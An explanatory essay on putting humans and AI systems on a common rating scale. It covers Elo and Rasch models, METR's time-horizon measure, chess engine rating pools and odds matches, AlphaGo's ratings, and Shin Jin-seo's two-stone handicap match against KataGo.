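# Measuring how far AI systems are ahead of the best humans

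## What does it take to put people and AI systems on one scale?

AI systems play chess and Go better than any human, and they have overtaken professionals at a number of other tasks. Reports of such results usually give a ranking, such as that the program won the match or scored higher than the people who took the same test. A ranking doesn't show how large the lead is. Measuring that requires a unit and a common scale, meaning a single set of numbers on which both people and AI systems have a place. It also requires choosing which people to compare the systems with. The top human at a task is the best living or recorded person at it, and a superhuman system is one that does better than the top human at that task under stated conditions.

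The size of the lead matters because we may learn little from human history about a contest with something far more able than people. In that history, people competed only with other people, and some writers on advanced AI hold that differences in ability between people are small compared with the differences that are possible.

### Ranks, intervals and ratios

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the operations used to produce their numbers and by how those numbers can be changed without losing information. This classification, from psychology, helps determine which conclusions a set of numbers can support.

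The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, record only rank order. Changing the ranks 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 300 loses no information, so the size of the gap between two numbers has no meaning.

An interval scale adds a way to establish that two differences are equal. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Their zeros and units are conventions, and a formula of the form x′ = ax + b converts one to the other. The difference between 20 and 40 °C is twice the difference between 10 and 20 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

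A ratio scale also has a true zero. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales, so "twice as long" means the same in any unit.

The claim that an engine's lead over the champion is twice the champion's lead over a club player is meaningful on an interval or ratio scale, but not on an ordinal one. The claim that the engine is twice as good as the champion needs a ratio scale. Statisticians have criticized this classification of scales, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide data analysis, but it is adequate for asking what "twice the gap" could mean.

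Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales, which is part of why it is hard to give an AI system an IQ. He also observed that psychologists seldom feel the lack of a true zero, because the human attributes they measure usually vary little compared with their absolute level.

### One curve for games, tests and tasks

Chess has had a working scale of skill for decades. Arpad Elo devised it, and the International Chess Federation, FIDE, has used it since 1970, as Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. An Elo rating is an estimate from game results, built so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

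expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating gap d | Expected score of the stronger player | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |

Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. After a game, each player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between their actual and expected scores. According to Berg, FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers and 10 for top players. A top player with an expected score of 64% therefore gains 3.6 rating points for a win.

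The formula gives a player's expected share of the points, without separating wins from draws. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) reports that a player rated 2,500 with the white pieces wins 69.3% of games against one rated 2,300, draws 17.3% and loses 13.4%. With a draw counted as half a point, that is 78% of the points. The formula gives 76%, and the advantage of moving first helps explain the difference.

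This is an interval scale, since two gaps count as equal when they produce the same expected score. FIDE (2023) calls its own scale "an arbitrary one", and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. The intervals also don't stay equal without adjustment. Milvang reports that real results had drifted away from FIDE's official table, and that FIDE responded in March 2024 by compressing the ratings between 1,000 and 2,000. A player rated 1,000 moved to 1,400 and one rated 1,500 moved to 1,700, so a gap of 500 points became 300 even though neither player's performance had changed.

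The same curve turns up in educational testing. An item response model estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

The Rasch formula is the Elo formula with a question as the opponent and a different unit. The test taker wins by answering correctly and loses otherwise. One unit of Rasch ability corresponds to about 174 Elo points. More elaborate versions, such as the one Jo and Wilson (2026) set out in *Position*, also let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. Two AI models with the same percentage of right answers can then receive different ability scores, depending on which questions they missed.

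METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses the curve a third time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and then ran AI systems on the same tasks. They fitted

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time that successful people took (a geometric mean), β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

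| Scale | In the player's place | In the opponent's place | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | rating of one player | rating of the other | game results |
| Rasch | ability of the test taker | difficulty of the question | right and wrong answers |
| Time horizon | log of the system's horizon | log of the human working time | successes and failures of AI systems, plus human timings |

The same curve relates task length to an AI system's success rate and opponent rating to a chess player's expected score, so changes in task length can be converted into Elo points. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a system completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. In chess, an expected score of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers an AI system's success rate about as much as adding 90 to 120 Elo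 points to an opponent lowers a chess player's expected score. This conversion uses only the shape of the curve, so it does not put coders and chess players in one ranking.

The methods in the table use people differently, which the table doesn't show. A person can be a player like any other in an Elo pool, or a test taker in a Rasch model. The time-horizon fit uses people to set the task lengths but doesn't rate them, so it gives no horizon for the top human.

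Equal multiples of human working time are not necessarily equal steps in ability, even though working time is a ratio scale, on which a horizon of two hours is exactly twice a horizon of one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a Rasch-type model, which estimates each task's difficulty partly from the results. Difficulty in that model has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and elsewhere rises roughly in line with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

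Using one curve for people and AI systems assumes that a given score means the same thing for both. Jo and Wilson argue that a test score is an inference about ability rather than a direct measurement, and that the inference assumes errors are random noise. That assumption is tolerable for people, but AI systems make errors that depend systematically on a question's wording, formatting or surrounding context, so the same score may reflect different things in a person and a machine. A shared scale needs what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both populations. However, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the errors of people and AI systems do correlate, given a good measure of difficulty. That evidence comes from additions and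 anagrams, which are simple tasks, so it supports a shared difficulty scale more firmly for such tasks than for open-ended work.

### Anchors and rating pools

The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of its predictions. Someone therefore has to choose an anchor, which is a player, model or population whose rating is set by convention, and all other ratings are measured relative to it. For example, a rating list might set one program's rating at 2,800, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 degrees.

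An anchor sets the scale only for players in the same rating pool, meaning players connected by games, either directly or through common opponents. Ratings from two pools with no games between them can't be compared. FIDE's list is a pool of people. Chess engines mostly play each other, and a website called the Computer Chess Rating Lists rates them. Berg analysed nearly 100,000 games from that site between engines rated from 2,901 to 3,496, when FIDE rated the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, 2,872. Subtracting his rating from the best engine's gives a lead of 624 points. If the site had set its anchor 500 points lower, the same games would have given a lead of 124 points.

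Even a rating point may not mean the same thing for people and engines. Berg compared the formula's predictions with the results of about 2.1 million games between strong human players and with those of the engine games. The weaker side scored somewhat better than predicted among people and somewhat worse among engines. These deviations are mostly modest, but they mean that a 200-point gap between people is not quite the same as a 200-point gap between engines.

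### When one side always wins

The top human can play the engine directly, but if the human loses every game, the results give only a lower bound on the gap between them. This is the perfect-score problem, and it also arises when one side solves every item on a test. No finite gap in the Elo formula produces an expected score of zero, so the larger the assumed gap, the better it fits a 100–0 result. An engine 1,500 points ahead and an engine 5,000 points ahead would both win 100–0 nearly every time. FIDE's regulations describe the rating difference for a perfect or zero score as "necessarily indeterminate" and print 800 as a notional figure.

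The bound is easy to work out. Let p be the human's chance of avoiding defeat in a single game. If the games are independent, the chance of losing all 100 is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. With 95% confidence, then, the human's expected score is below about 3%, and the formula turns 3% into a gap of at least about 600 points. (If a draw is the most the human could hope for, each escape is worth only half a point and the bound rises to about 730.)

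Raising the lower bound on the gap soon takes more games than any champion will play. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker side's expected score is 0.32%, and the human would have to lose about 950 games in a row to show that the gap is at least that large. Showing a gap of at least 1,400 points would take about 9,500 straight losses, and each further 400 points multiplies the number by ten.

Rating systems also have a ceiling, a point above which they cannot distinguish better from worse, and FIDE's is low. FIDE calculates ratings with a table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the Elo formula a "close approximation" of that table. At a difference of 750 points, the formula gives the stronger side an expected score of 98.7%, while the table gives 100%. As ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains, a grandmaster rated 2,650 therefore gains no points for beating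 a player rated 1,900 and loses five for a draw. Since December 2024, FIDE has left some rapid and blitz games unrated when the players are 600 or more points apart, according to its *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024).

Task suites have the same problem. To estimate a system's ability, METR needs some tasks that the system can solve and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for it, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.4, as one would expect when the suite no longer has enough tasks that are too hard for the system.

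In games, we can get around this problem by linking the two sides through intermediate players. Suppose the top human scores 24% against a weakened engine, the weakened engine scores 9% against a better one, and that one scores 9% against the full-strength program. The gaps are 200, 400 and 400 points, for a total of 1,000. With 100 games at each step and no draws, the margin of error on the total is about 185 points either way. The human plays 100 games instead of 950 and wins some of them. This method assumes that gaps add up from step to step, even when the players are of different kinds, and Berg's two databases give some reason to doubt that they do so exactly.

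### Which human?

In chess, it is clear who the best human is because FIDE publishes a ranking of players based on their tournament results. Most other fields have no such ranking, so a claim that an AI system has reached "human level" may refer to almost anyone. Romero and colleagues object that the people in such comparisons are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They propose using the whole world population as the reference group and grading a question by how few people could answer it. On a logarithmic scale with base ten, one person in a hundred could answer a level 2 question.

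Comparison with experts is a harder test for AI systems, but it still doesn't compare them with the best humans. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report an average of about 70% for experts in the field and 85 to 88% for the leading AI models at the time of their comparison. A model that scores 88% is ahead of the average expert, but we can't tell from an average how the best chemist or physicist would have done, and we would need that score to call the model superhuman.

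METR compares AI systems with hired professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average. To check how much the choice of person matters, Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to both outside contractors and the maintainers, who knew the code well. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A factor of 5 to 18 is about 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, or some 16 to 29 months of AI progress at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025.

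## How far ahead of the best players are chess engines?

Magnus Carlsen holds the record for the highest official rating, 2,882, which he first reached in May 2014. On the lists that volunteers compute from games between engines, the strongest programs are rated from about 3,600 to about 4,100. Subtraction gives a lead of between 700 and 1,200 points, but the engines are rated in a separate pool, and the last games connecting it to human players are nearly twenty years old. Working forward from those games gives a lead of roughly 600 to 900 points, though none of the links between them and today's engine ratings is strong.

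### One engine, five ratings

Stockfish is a free program developed by volunteers, and version 18 came out in early 2026. CEGT, a group of testers, rates version 18 at 3,612 after 2,800 games (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*). Another group, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), rates it at 3,829 in Chess324, where the kings, rooks and pawns start on their usual squares and the other pieces are shuffled (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). In Fischer Random, which shuffles the whole back rank, its rating is 4,093. A forum thread, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, puts it at 3,804 at a short time control, and Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, puts it at 3,875 at a long one.

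| List | Stockfish 18 | Lead over 2,882 | Points the formula gives Carlsen in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 3,612 | 730 | 15 |
| Short time control list | 3,804 | 922 | 5 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | 3,829 | 947 | 4 |
| Pohl, 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 3,875 | 993 | 3 |
| CCRL, Fischer Random | 4,093 | 1,211 | 1 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of anchor. Pohl's list uses Stockfish 19, set at 3,905. He calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine chess has had no realistic human ratings since engines became superhuman.

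Ratings also depend on thinking time. An engine plays better with more of it, yet its rating tends to be lower on the slower lists. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on CCRL's blitz list and about 3,600 on its rapid list, and concluded that at least one figure had to be wrong. John Kominek, who runs engine experiments as a hobby, replied in the same discussion that the two lists are unconnected pools and that each ranks its own members correctly. He explained that rating gaps shrink with longer thinking time because both sides make fewer mistakes, which leaves the better engine less to exploit.

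An engine's rating also depends on the computer it runs on and the time it is given, and human ratings have no equivalent of the computer. On its main lists, CCRL adjusts for differences in speed by using one Intel desktop processor, the i7-4770K, as the standard and giving engines less time on faster machines. But the top entry on the blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May, Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792, ran on eight processors, while CEGT's figure for Stockfish 18 is for one.

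### The last games against people

Serious matches between engines and people are few, and the best-known fall within ten years.

| Year | Engine | Opponent | Score for the engine | Lead implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 | 58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3–3 | 0 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Garry Kasparov | 2–2 | 0 |
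| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5–0.5 | 417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 | 120 |

Matches this short give little information about the size of a gap. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov when he was world champion, won two games, lost one and drew three. If we treat those games as a sample, the 95% range runs from about 140 points behind him to about 310 ahead. Hydra's result against Adams, who was among the world's top ten, is much more lopsided, but it is also based on six games. In 2006 one of Kramnik's two losses came from overlooking a mate in one, and that move accounts for a good part of the 120 points.

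No world champion has played a serious match on level terms against an engine since then. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires. It examined about 20,000 positions a second, roughly a twentieth of the speed one poster reported for the same engine on a notebook computer in *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?*, a forum thread started by Morales (2021). In that thread, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who had worked on the engine Rybka, gave Pocket Fritz's performance rating as 2,938. He added that the margin of error for such a score is huge, because half a point less would have cut the rating by about 125. The opponents were also well below the world elite, so the estimate depends on the upper end of the curve relating scores to rating differences, where a single draw changes it considerably.

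Kaufman put more trust in a different link between engine and human ratings. Rybka 2.3.2a played several matches against grandmasters in the late 2000s. Some were at pawn odds. Others were normal chess, except that the engine had less time and a limited opening book, and the human always played White. He thought the differences in time and color were easy enough to allow for, and estimated that Rybka performed at somewhat over 2,900 on FIDE's scale under tournament conditions. CCRL rated that version at 2,961 on one processor and 3,017 on four in its rapid list, so he judged the list to be perhaps 50 points too high.

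That gives a chain. Stockfish 17.1, at about 3,600 on the rapid list, is some 580 to 640 points above Rybka. If Rybka was worth 2,900 against people, Stockfish is worth about 3,480 to 3,540, which is 600 to 660 points more than Carlsen's peak. (This assumes that CCRL's zero has not moved since 2021.)

A second chain runs through the SSDF, a Swedish group whose rating list is now defunct. In its early years the SSDF compared its list with results against people and repeatedly lowered it, by a total of about 280 points according to Kominek's figures. The last cut, of 100 points, came in 2000. When the testers changed computers, they played the old machines against the new ones, so in principle the later ratings are still tied to those human games. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates Stockfish 12 at 3,549, which is 667 points above Carlsen's peak. The agreement with the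 Rybka chain is reassuring, though Kominek says the SSDF's data from games against people were never as good as one would have liked.

Estimates based on Pocket Fritz give a larger lead. Another poster in Morales's thread noted that CEGT's list put Stockfish 13 828 points above the desktop version of the engine inside Pocket Fritz. Adding that to Pocket Fritz's 2,938 gives 3,766, a lead of 884. Even if the phone's true strength was 2,800, which Kaufman already thought remarkable, the lead is still about 750, before allowing for the desktop version's faster hardware. Kaufman took this as a strong argument that the lists were too low near the top of the human range, the opposite of what his Rybka estimate suggested. He still called the Rybka matches the most solid information available, and several matches against grandmasters seem a better basis than Pocket Fritz's ten games against a weaker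 field.

All of these chains assume that rating gaps between engines can be added together, and an experiment by Kominek shows that this can produce large errors. He had several versions of Stockfish play each other with a small search budget, then raised the budget in steps and had each version play only against itself. Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 without levelling off, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600. These ratings put the older versions 400 points ahead, but Kominek says that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 on equal budgets. Each rating came from a long series of games, with none between versions at the higher budgets to check it, and the resulting error was far larger than the usual error bars. The rating lists include many more games between different engines, but very few between engines and people.

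A weakened engine would be a better link between human and engine ratings if somebody calibrated it. Stockfish has a setting that limits its strength to a stated rating, and one contributor to Morales's thread believed that the 2,850 setting was close to a human rated 2,850 at blitz. Kaufman tested that setting in 500 blitz games against another engine. The weakened Stockfish scored a rating above 3,200 on CCRL's blitz scale, and he judged the label at least 400 points too low for blitz. He had no data for slow games. Strong grandmasters would have to play the weakened engine a few hundred times under tournament conditions to settle the matter, and Kominek doubts that this will happen without prize money.

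### Draws and the 4,000 ceiling

Engines near the top of the rating lists draw most of their games. On CCRL's blitz list, 46% of all games are draws, but the share is 75% for the leader and 90% for Reckless, another of the strongest programs. The top 35 entries are within about 90 rating points of each other.

Draws limit how large a rating gap can get. Suppose the weaker side can hold a draw in a share q of its games against a given opponent, whatever that opponent does. Its expected score is then at least q/2, and the gap cannot exceed

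400 × log₁₀((2 − q) / q).

| Share of games the weaker side can always draw | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | 798 |
| 20% | 382 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 90% | 35 |

Kominek found that from version 12 on, Stockfish could always draw a certain share of the starting positions he used, so the rating difference stopped growing no matter how much stronger its opponent became. People call this compression at the top. An engine can improve a good deal and gain almost no rating points, because the games in which the improvement would have shown end in draws anyway.

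Testers can reduce the effect of draws in two ways. One is to choose openings that already favour one side, let each engine play both colours, and judge the result by the pair of games. Pohl does this, and in his 39,000 games White won 36.5% and Black won only 41 games. The engines differ in how often they win with White and how often they avoid losing with Black. In tests of this kind, the developers of Stockfish found version 15 only 36 points ahead of version 14, yet it won nine times as many pairs as it lost. If those decisive pairs were treated as games, the gap would be about 380 points. The other way is to leave out the draws. Ed Schröder did so for one list in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, and Stockfish 13, with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, received a rating of 4,098. These methods measure different things, and neither is more correct than the ordinary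 one. But their results make it hard to conclude from bunched ratings alone that engines have stopped improving.

Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that the Elo scale tops out at about 4,000. He reasons that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough. A sufficiently strong program will always reach that draw, so even a player with perfect knowledge of every position couldn't beat it.

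The argument for a rating ceiling is sound if chess is a draw, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Friedel's figure of 4,000 is his own estimate, given without a calculation, and he asked ChatGPT to draw the curve in his article so that it flattens at 4,000. A reader replied that he had extrapolated the rising share of draws in computer games around 2010 and arrived at 3,800, or perhaps nearer 3,700. Reckless already has a rating of 4,101 on CCRL's Fischer Random list, but that doesn't refute Friedel, who has ordinary chess and the conventional human scale in mind. To interpret a ceiling, readers need to know the rating scale's anchor and the starting position.

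If perfect play is rated 4,000 on Carlsen's scale, the formula implies that Carlsen at his best would draw about one game in 310 against a perfect player and lose the rest. If it is rated 3,700, he would draw about one in 56. The disagreement over the ceiling is therefore about how often the best human can get through a whole game without a losing mistake against an opponent who never makes one.

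### Judging the moves

The separate pools would matter less if we could rate players from the quality of their moves alone. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth tried this in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). They used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in positions from many tournament games, then compared its evaluations with the moves that players of known rating chose. Their model has two parameters for each skill level. Sensitivity describes how well a player tells slightly better moves from slightly worse ones, and consistency describes how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. Fitting these to games at each rating level produces a conversion from move quality to FIDE points, so a player can be rated without having faced any particular opponent.

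Average error per move falls in a nearly straight line as rating rises, and the line that Regan and his colleagues fitted reaches zero error at a rating of about 3,570. On that line, a player at Carlsen's peak rating loses four or five hundredths of a pawn per move. A perfect player would be rated only about 690 points above Carlsen's peak, and Carlsen at his peak would draw about one game in 27 against it.

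This estimate starts from human ratings, which is a major strength, and it is close to the estimates from the Rybka and SSDF chains. I would not rely on this agreement, because all three could be wrong in the same direction.

The line was fitted to games played by people, few of them rated above 2,700, so its last 900 points are extrapolation. The method also relies on Rybka 3 to evaluate moves. Rybka 3 is far weaker than today's engines, so where a perfect player calculated further than Rybka did, the method would count the better move as an error.

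In *Who Is the Master?* (2017), Jean-Marc Alliot ran Stockfish on about 26,000 games by world champions and recorded how the evaluation of the position tended to change after each champion's moves. He used these records to calculate the expected result of a match between any two champions, even if they had never met. Carlsen in 2013 ranked first, with an expected score of about 52% against Kramnik at his best and 54% against Bobby Fischer or Kasparov at theirs. Those scores correspond to gaps of roughly 14 and 28 Elo points. The method can't extend the ranking to Stockfish itself, because an engine detects almost no errors when it evaluates its own moves.

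### Games with a piece missing

Engines and grandmasters both still win games in matches where the engine starts without a pawn or a piece. This handicap makes the matches close enough for the score to help measure the engine's lead.

In an early handicap match in 2007, the engine Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in each of eight games and won 5.5–2.5. The next year it lost 4.5–3.5 to Vadim Milov, rated just over 2,700, in a match that mixed several kinds of handicap. By then, grandmasters needed a handicap of roughly a pawn to compete with Rybka.

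Komodo, the engine that Kaufman worked on next, played stronger opponents. In January 2016 it played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, with 45 minutes a side and 15 extra seconds a move. Nakamura had an extra pawn in two of the games, a rook against a knight in another, and several free opening moves in the last. He drew the first three and lost the fourth. A knight was too large a handicap for Komodo in 2020, when the grandmaster David Smerdon won 5–1 at those odds with 15 minutes a side and 10 extra seconds a move.

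An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will answer well. When it starts a knight down, it rates every line as bad and may drift into exchanges that make the opponent's task easy. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, has since gained separate networks trained for games it begins with a piece missing. These networks keep the position complicated, which gives the opponent more chances to make mistakes. The knight-odds version has beaten grandmasters at blitz, and versions that give up a rook or a queen play against the public on the website Lichess.

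At blitz, the gap between Leela and some grandmasters is worth more than a knight, while in Smerdon's slower games the gap between him and Komodo was worth less than a knight. These results don't conflict, because the time controls differed and so did the engines' skill at playing with less material. We can't determine from the scores alone how much each difference contributed.

Converting either result into a rating lead for the engine requires knowing how many points a knight is worth, which is circular because estimating the knight's value requires knowing the lead. Smerdon's 5–1 win puts Komodo without its knight about 280 points below him. If Komodo was 900 points stronger than Smerdon with equal material, the knight was worth 1,180 points. If it was 1,200 points stronger, the knight was worth 1,480. The match fits both equally well because it measures only the difference between the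 knight's value and Komodo's lead.

We also can't find the knight's value by testing it in games between other players, because it depends on how well the side that receives the knight can hold on to an advantage. A top engine that gives up a knight to another top engine loses practically every game, which makes the value too large to measure, while a beginner playing another beginner may well win the knight back after the next blunder. The value also differs between a grandmaster and a club player, and for the same grandmaster between a three-minute game and a three-hour one.

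Odds matches can place a handicapped engine on the human rating scale. People sometimes beat Leela when it plays without a knight, so enough games against rated grandmasters at a fixed time control could give the handicapped Leela a rating as reliable as any human player's. Repeating the matches with each new version would show whether engines are still improving relative to people, even when engines can no longer beat one another. The rating gap between Leela with and without the knight would remain unknown.

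## How far ahead of the best professionals are Go programs?

We can learn more from handicap games in Go than in chess, because a Go game ends with a score in points as well as a winner. Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Black moves first, so in an even game White receives compensation, called komi. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview that fair komi is about 7.5 points.

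In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a head start of two stones, worth about 18.5 points, against the program KataGo and won two of three games. This result suggests that KataGo is roughly two stones stronger than he is. That is much less than DeepMind's ratings for its AlphaGo programs would imply, but three games are too few for a precise estimate.

### Stones as a unit

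In a handicap game the weaker player takes Black and puts two or more stones on the board before White's first move. White also keeps only half a point of komi, to prevent draws. Morse values a full stone at about 14 points. If each stone after the second adds that much, three stones give Black a lead of about 32 points and six stones about 75. One amateur rank corresponds to about one stone, so players three ranks apart need a handicap of about three stones.

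Handicap stones, like piece odds in chess, make it possible to measure a lead even when one side would win every even game. The players add stones until the games become close, and the number of stones then measures the lead. But a stone, like a missing knight, isn't worth a fixed number of Elo points. The margin of victory adds information too, since the Elo formula treats a loss by half a point the same as a loss by 50 points.

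### AlphaGo's ratings

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built several versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) gives Elo ratings for four of them. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. That score corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, which would put Lee Sedol at about 3,500 on the paper's scale.

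| Version | Best-known result | Rating | Lead over Lee Sedol at 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion | 3,144 | −360 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 240 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against professionals, 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,858 | 1,360 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 | 1,690 |

If the last figure were right, Lee would win about one game in 17,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

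Silver and colleagues calculated the ratings from a tournament, played at five seconds a move, between the four versions and AlphaGo Zero's neural network playing without search. They used a program called BayesElo to find the ratings that best fitted the results. They kept AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their ratings from DeepMind's earlier work, which had been set relative to Fan Hui's own rating. They also included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and explained that without these the ratings would be unrealistically high because of "self-play bias".

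Self-play bias arises because the versions are closely related. If an old version keeps making a certain mistake and a new version has learned to exploit it, the new version may win nearly every game between them, which the formula turns into a gap of many hundreds of points. People may not make that mistake, and the new version would then gain much less against them.

The two human matches correct this bias only at the lower end of the scale. They tie the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee to human ratings, but the next 1,450 points, up to AlphaGo Zero, come from games between DeepMind's own programs. Master's 60 straight online wins are independent evidence that it was far stronger than professionals, but they only show, with 95% confidence, that the gap was at least about 520 points. We can't tell from those games whether the true gap was 600 or 1,360.

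In May 2017, DeepMind also said that Master could give AlphaGo Lee a three-stone handicap. Their published ratings are 1,119 points apart, which makes a stone worth about 370 points. This estimate, too, comes from games between related programs.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

David Wu developed KataGo, an open-source program that volunteers help to train. Professionals like to study with it because it predicts the final margin as well as the chance of winning. Shin played it in Seoul ten years after Lee's match with AlphaGo.

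Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought that people could not beat AI in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage.

Shin had five hours for each game, followed by a single overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds a move. It ran in parallel on four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card from 2020, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. Korea JoongAng Daily says this reportedly let it examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. It puts Shin's head start at about 17 points, a little below the 18.5 that most reports give.

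| Game | Result | Points Shin lost from his head start of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo placed its second stone on an intersection that people hardly ever choose. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. He kept the lead until a fight in the middle of the game went badly for him, and he then lost five stones in a corner.

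In the second game he steered into a joseki, a standard opening sequence, of more than 50 moves that he had memorized. It settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less space to catch up. He had planned to avoid fighting, but later cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. The third game had no large fights, and The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

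Shin's average loss over the three games was about 23 points, and the median was 14. Both are within ten points of the value of the head start, so two stones seems to have been a reasonable choice. Most of the loss against a program comes from small mistakes. Morse describes the human repeatedly playing moves a fraction of a point worse than the best ones. In the third game, Shin lost 7 points over about 110 moves, an average of about 0.06 points per move.

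These margins are an imperfect measure of skill. A player who is ahead will give up points to simplify the position, and Morse thinks Shin did so on purpose in the third game. A player who is behind takes risks that often make the final margin larger, so the 47 points in the first game probably overstate how much worse Shin played. Morse calls it absurd to think that Shin could have kept an ordinary game close just by moving first and giving no komi, though he points out that 7 points is less than fair komi, which would imply exactly that.

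KataGo's settings probably also helped Shin. The program has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by having copies of it play each other with unequal amounts of search. The copy with more search learned to choose difficult moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer wrongly, much as Leela's special networks do in chess when they start without a piece. Morse believes that the organizers turned some of these features down. Shin said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. According to Morse, the sponsors want to hold a match every year, and next time they may turn the handicap mode on and let KataGo think during its opponent's turns, with the handicap still at two stones.

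### What three games can settle

Many Go experts had expected Shin to do worse. The Korea Times reports that a single win would have counted as a success and that some analysts thought he might need even six stones. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, KataGo had beaten professionals at three and four stones before. In *Code Name*, on a Go forum, xela (2026) expected a handicap of three or four stones for a different series between professionals and an AI, based on KataGo's handicap games in 2024.

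The six-stone forecast looks too high for Shin under these conditions. A six-stone handicap would have put him about 75 points ahead, and he lost 47 points even in the game that went badly. A three-stone forecast is much harder to rule out.

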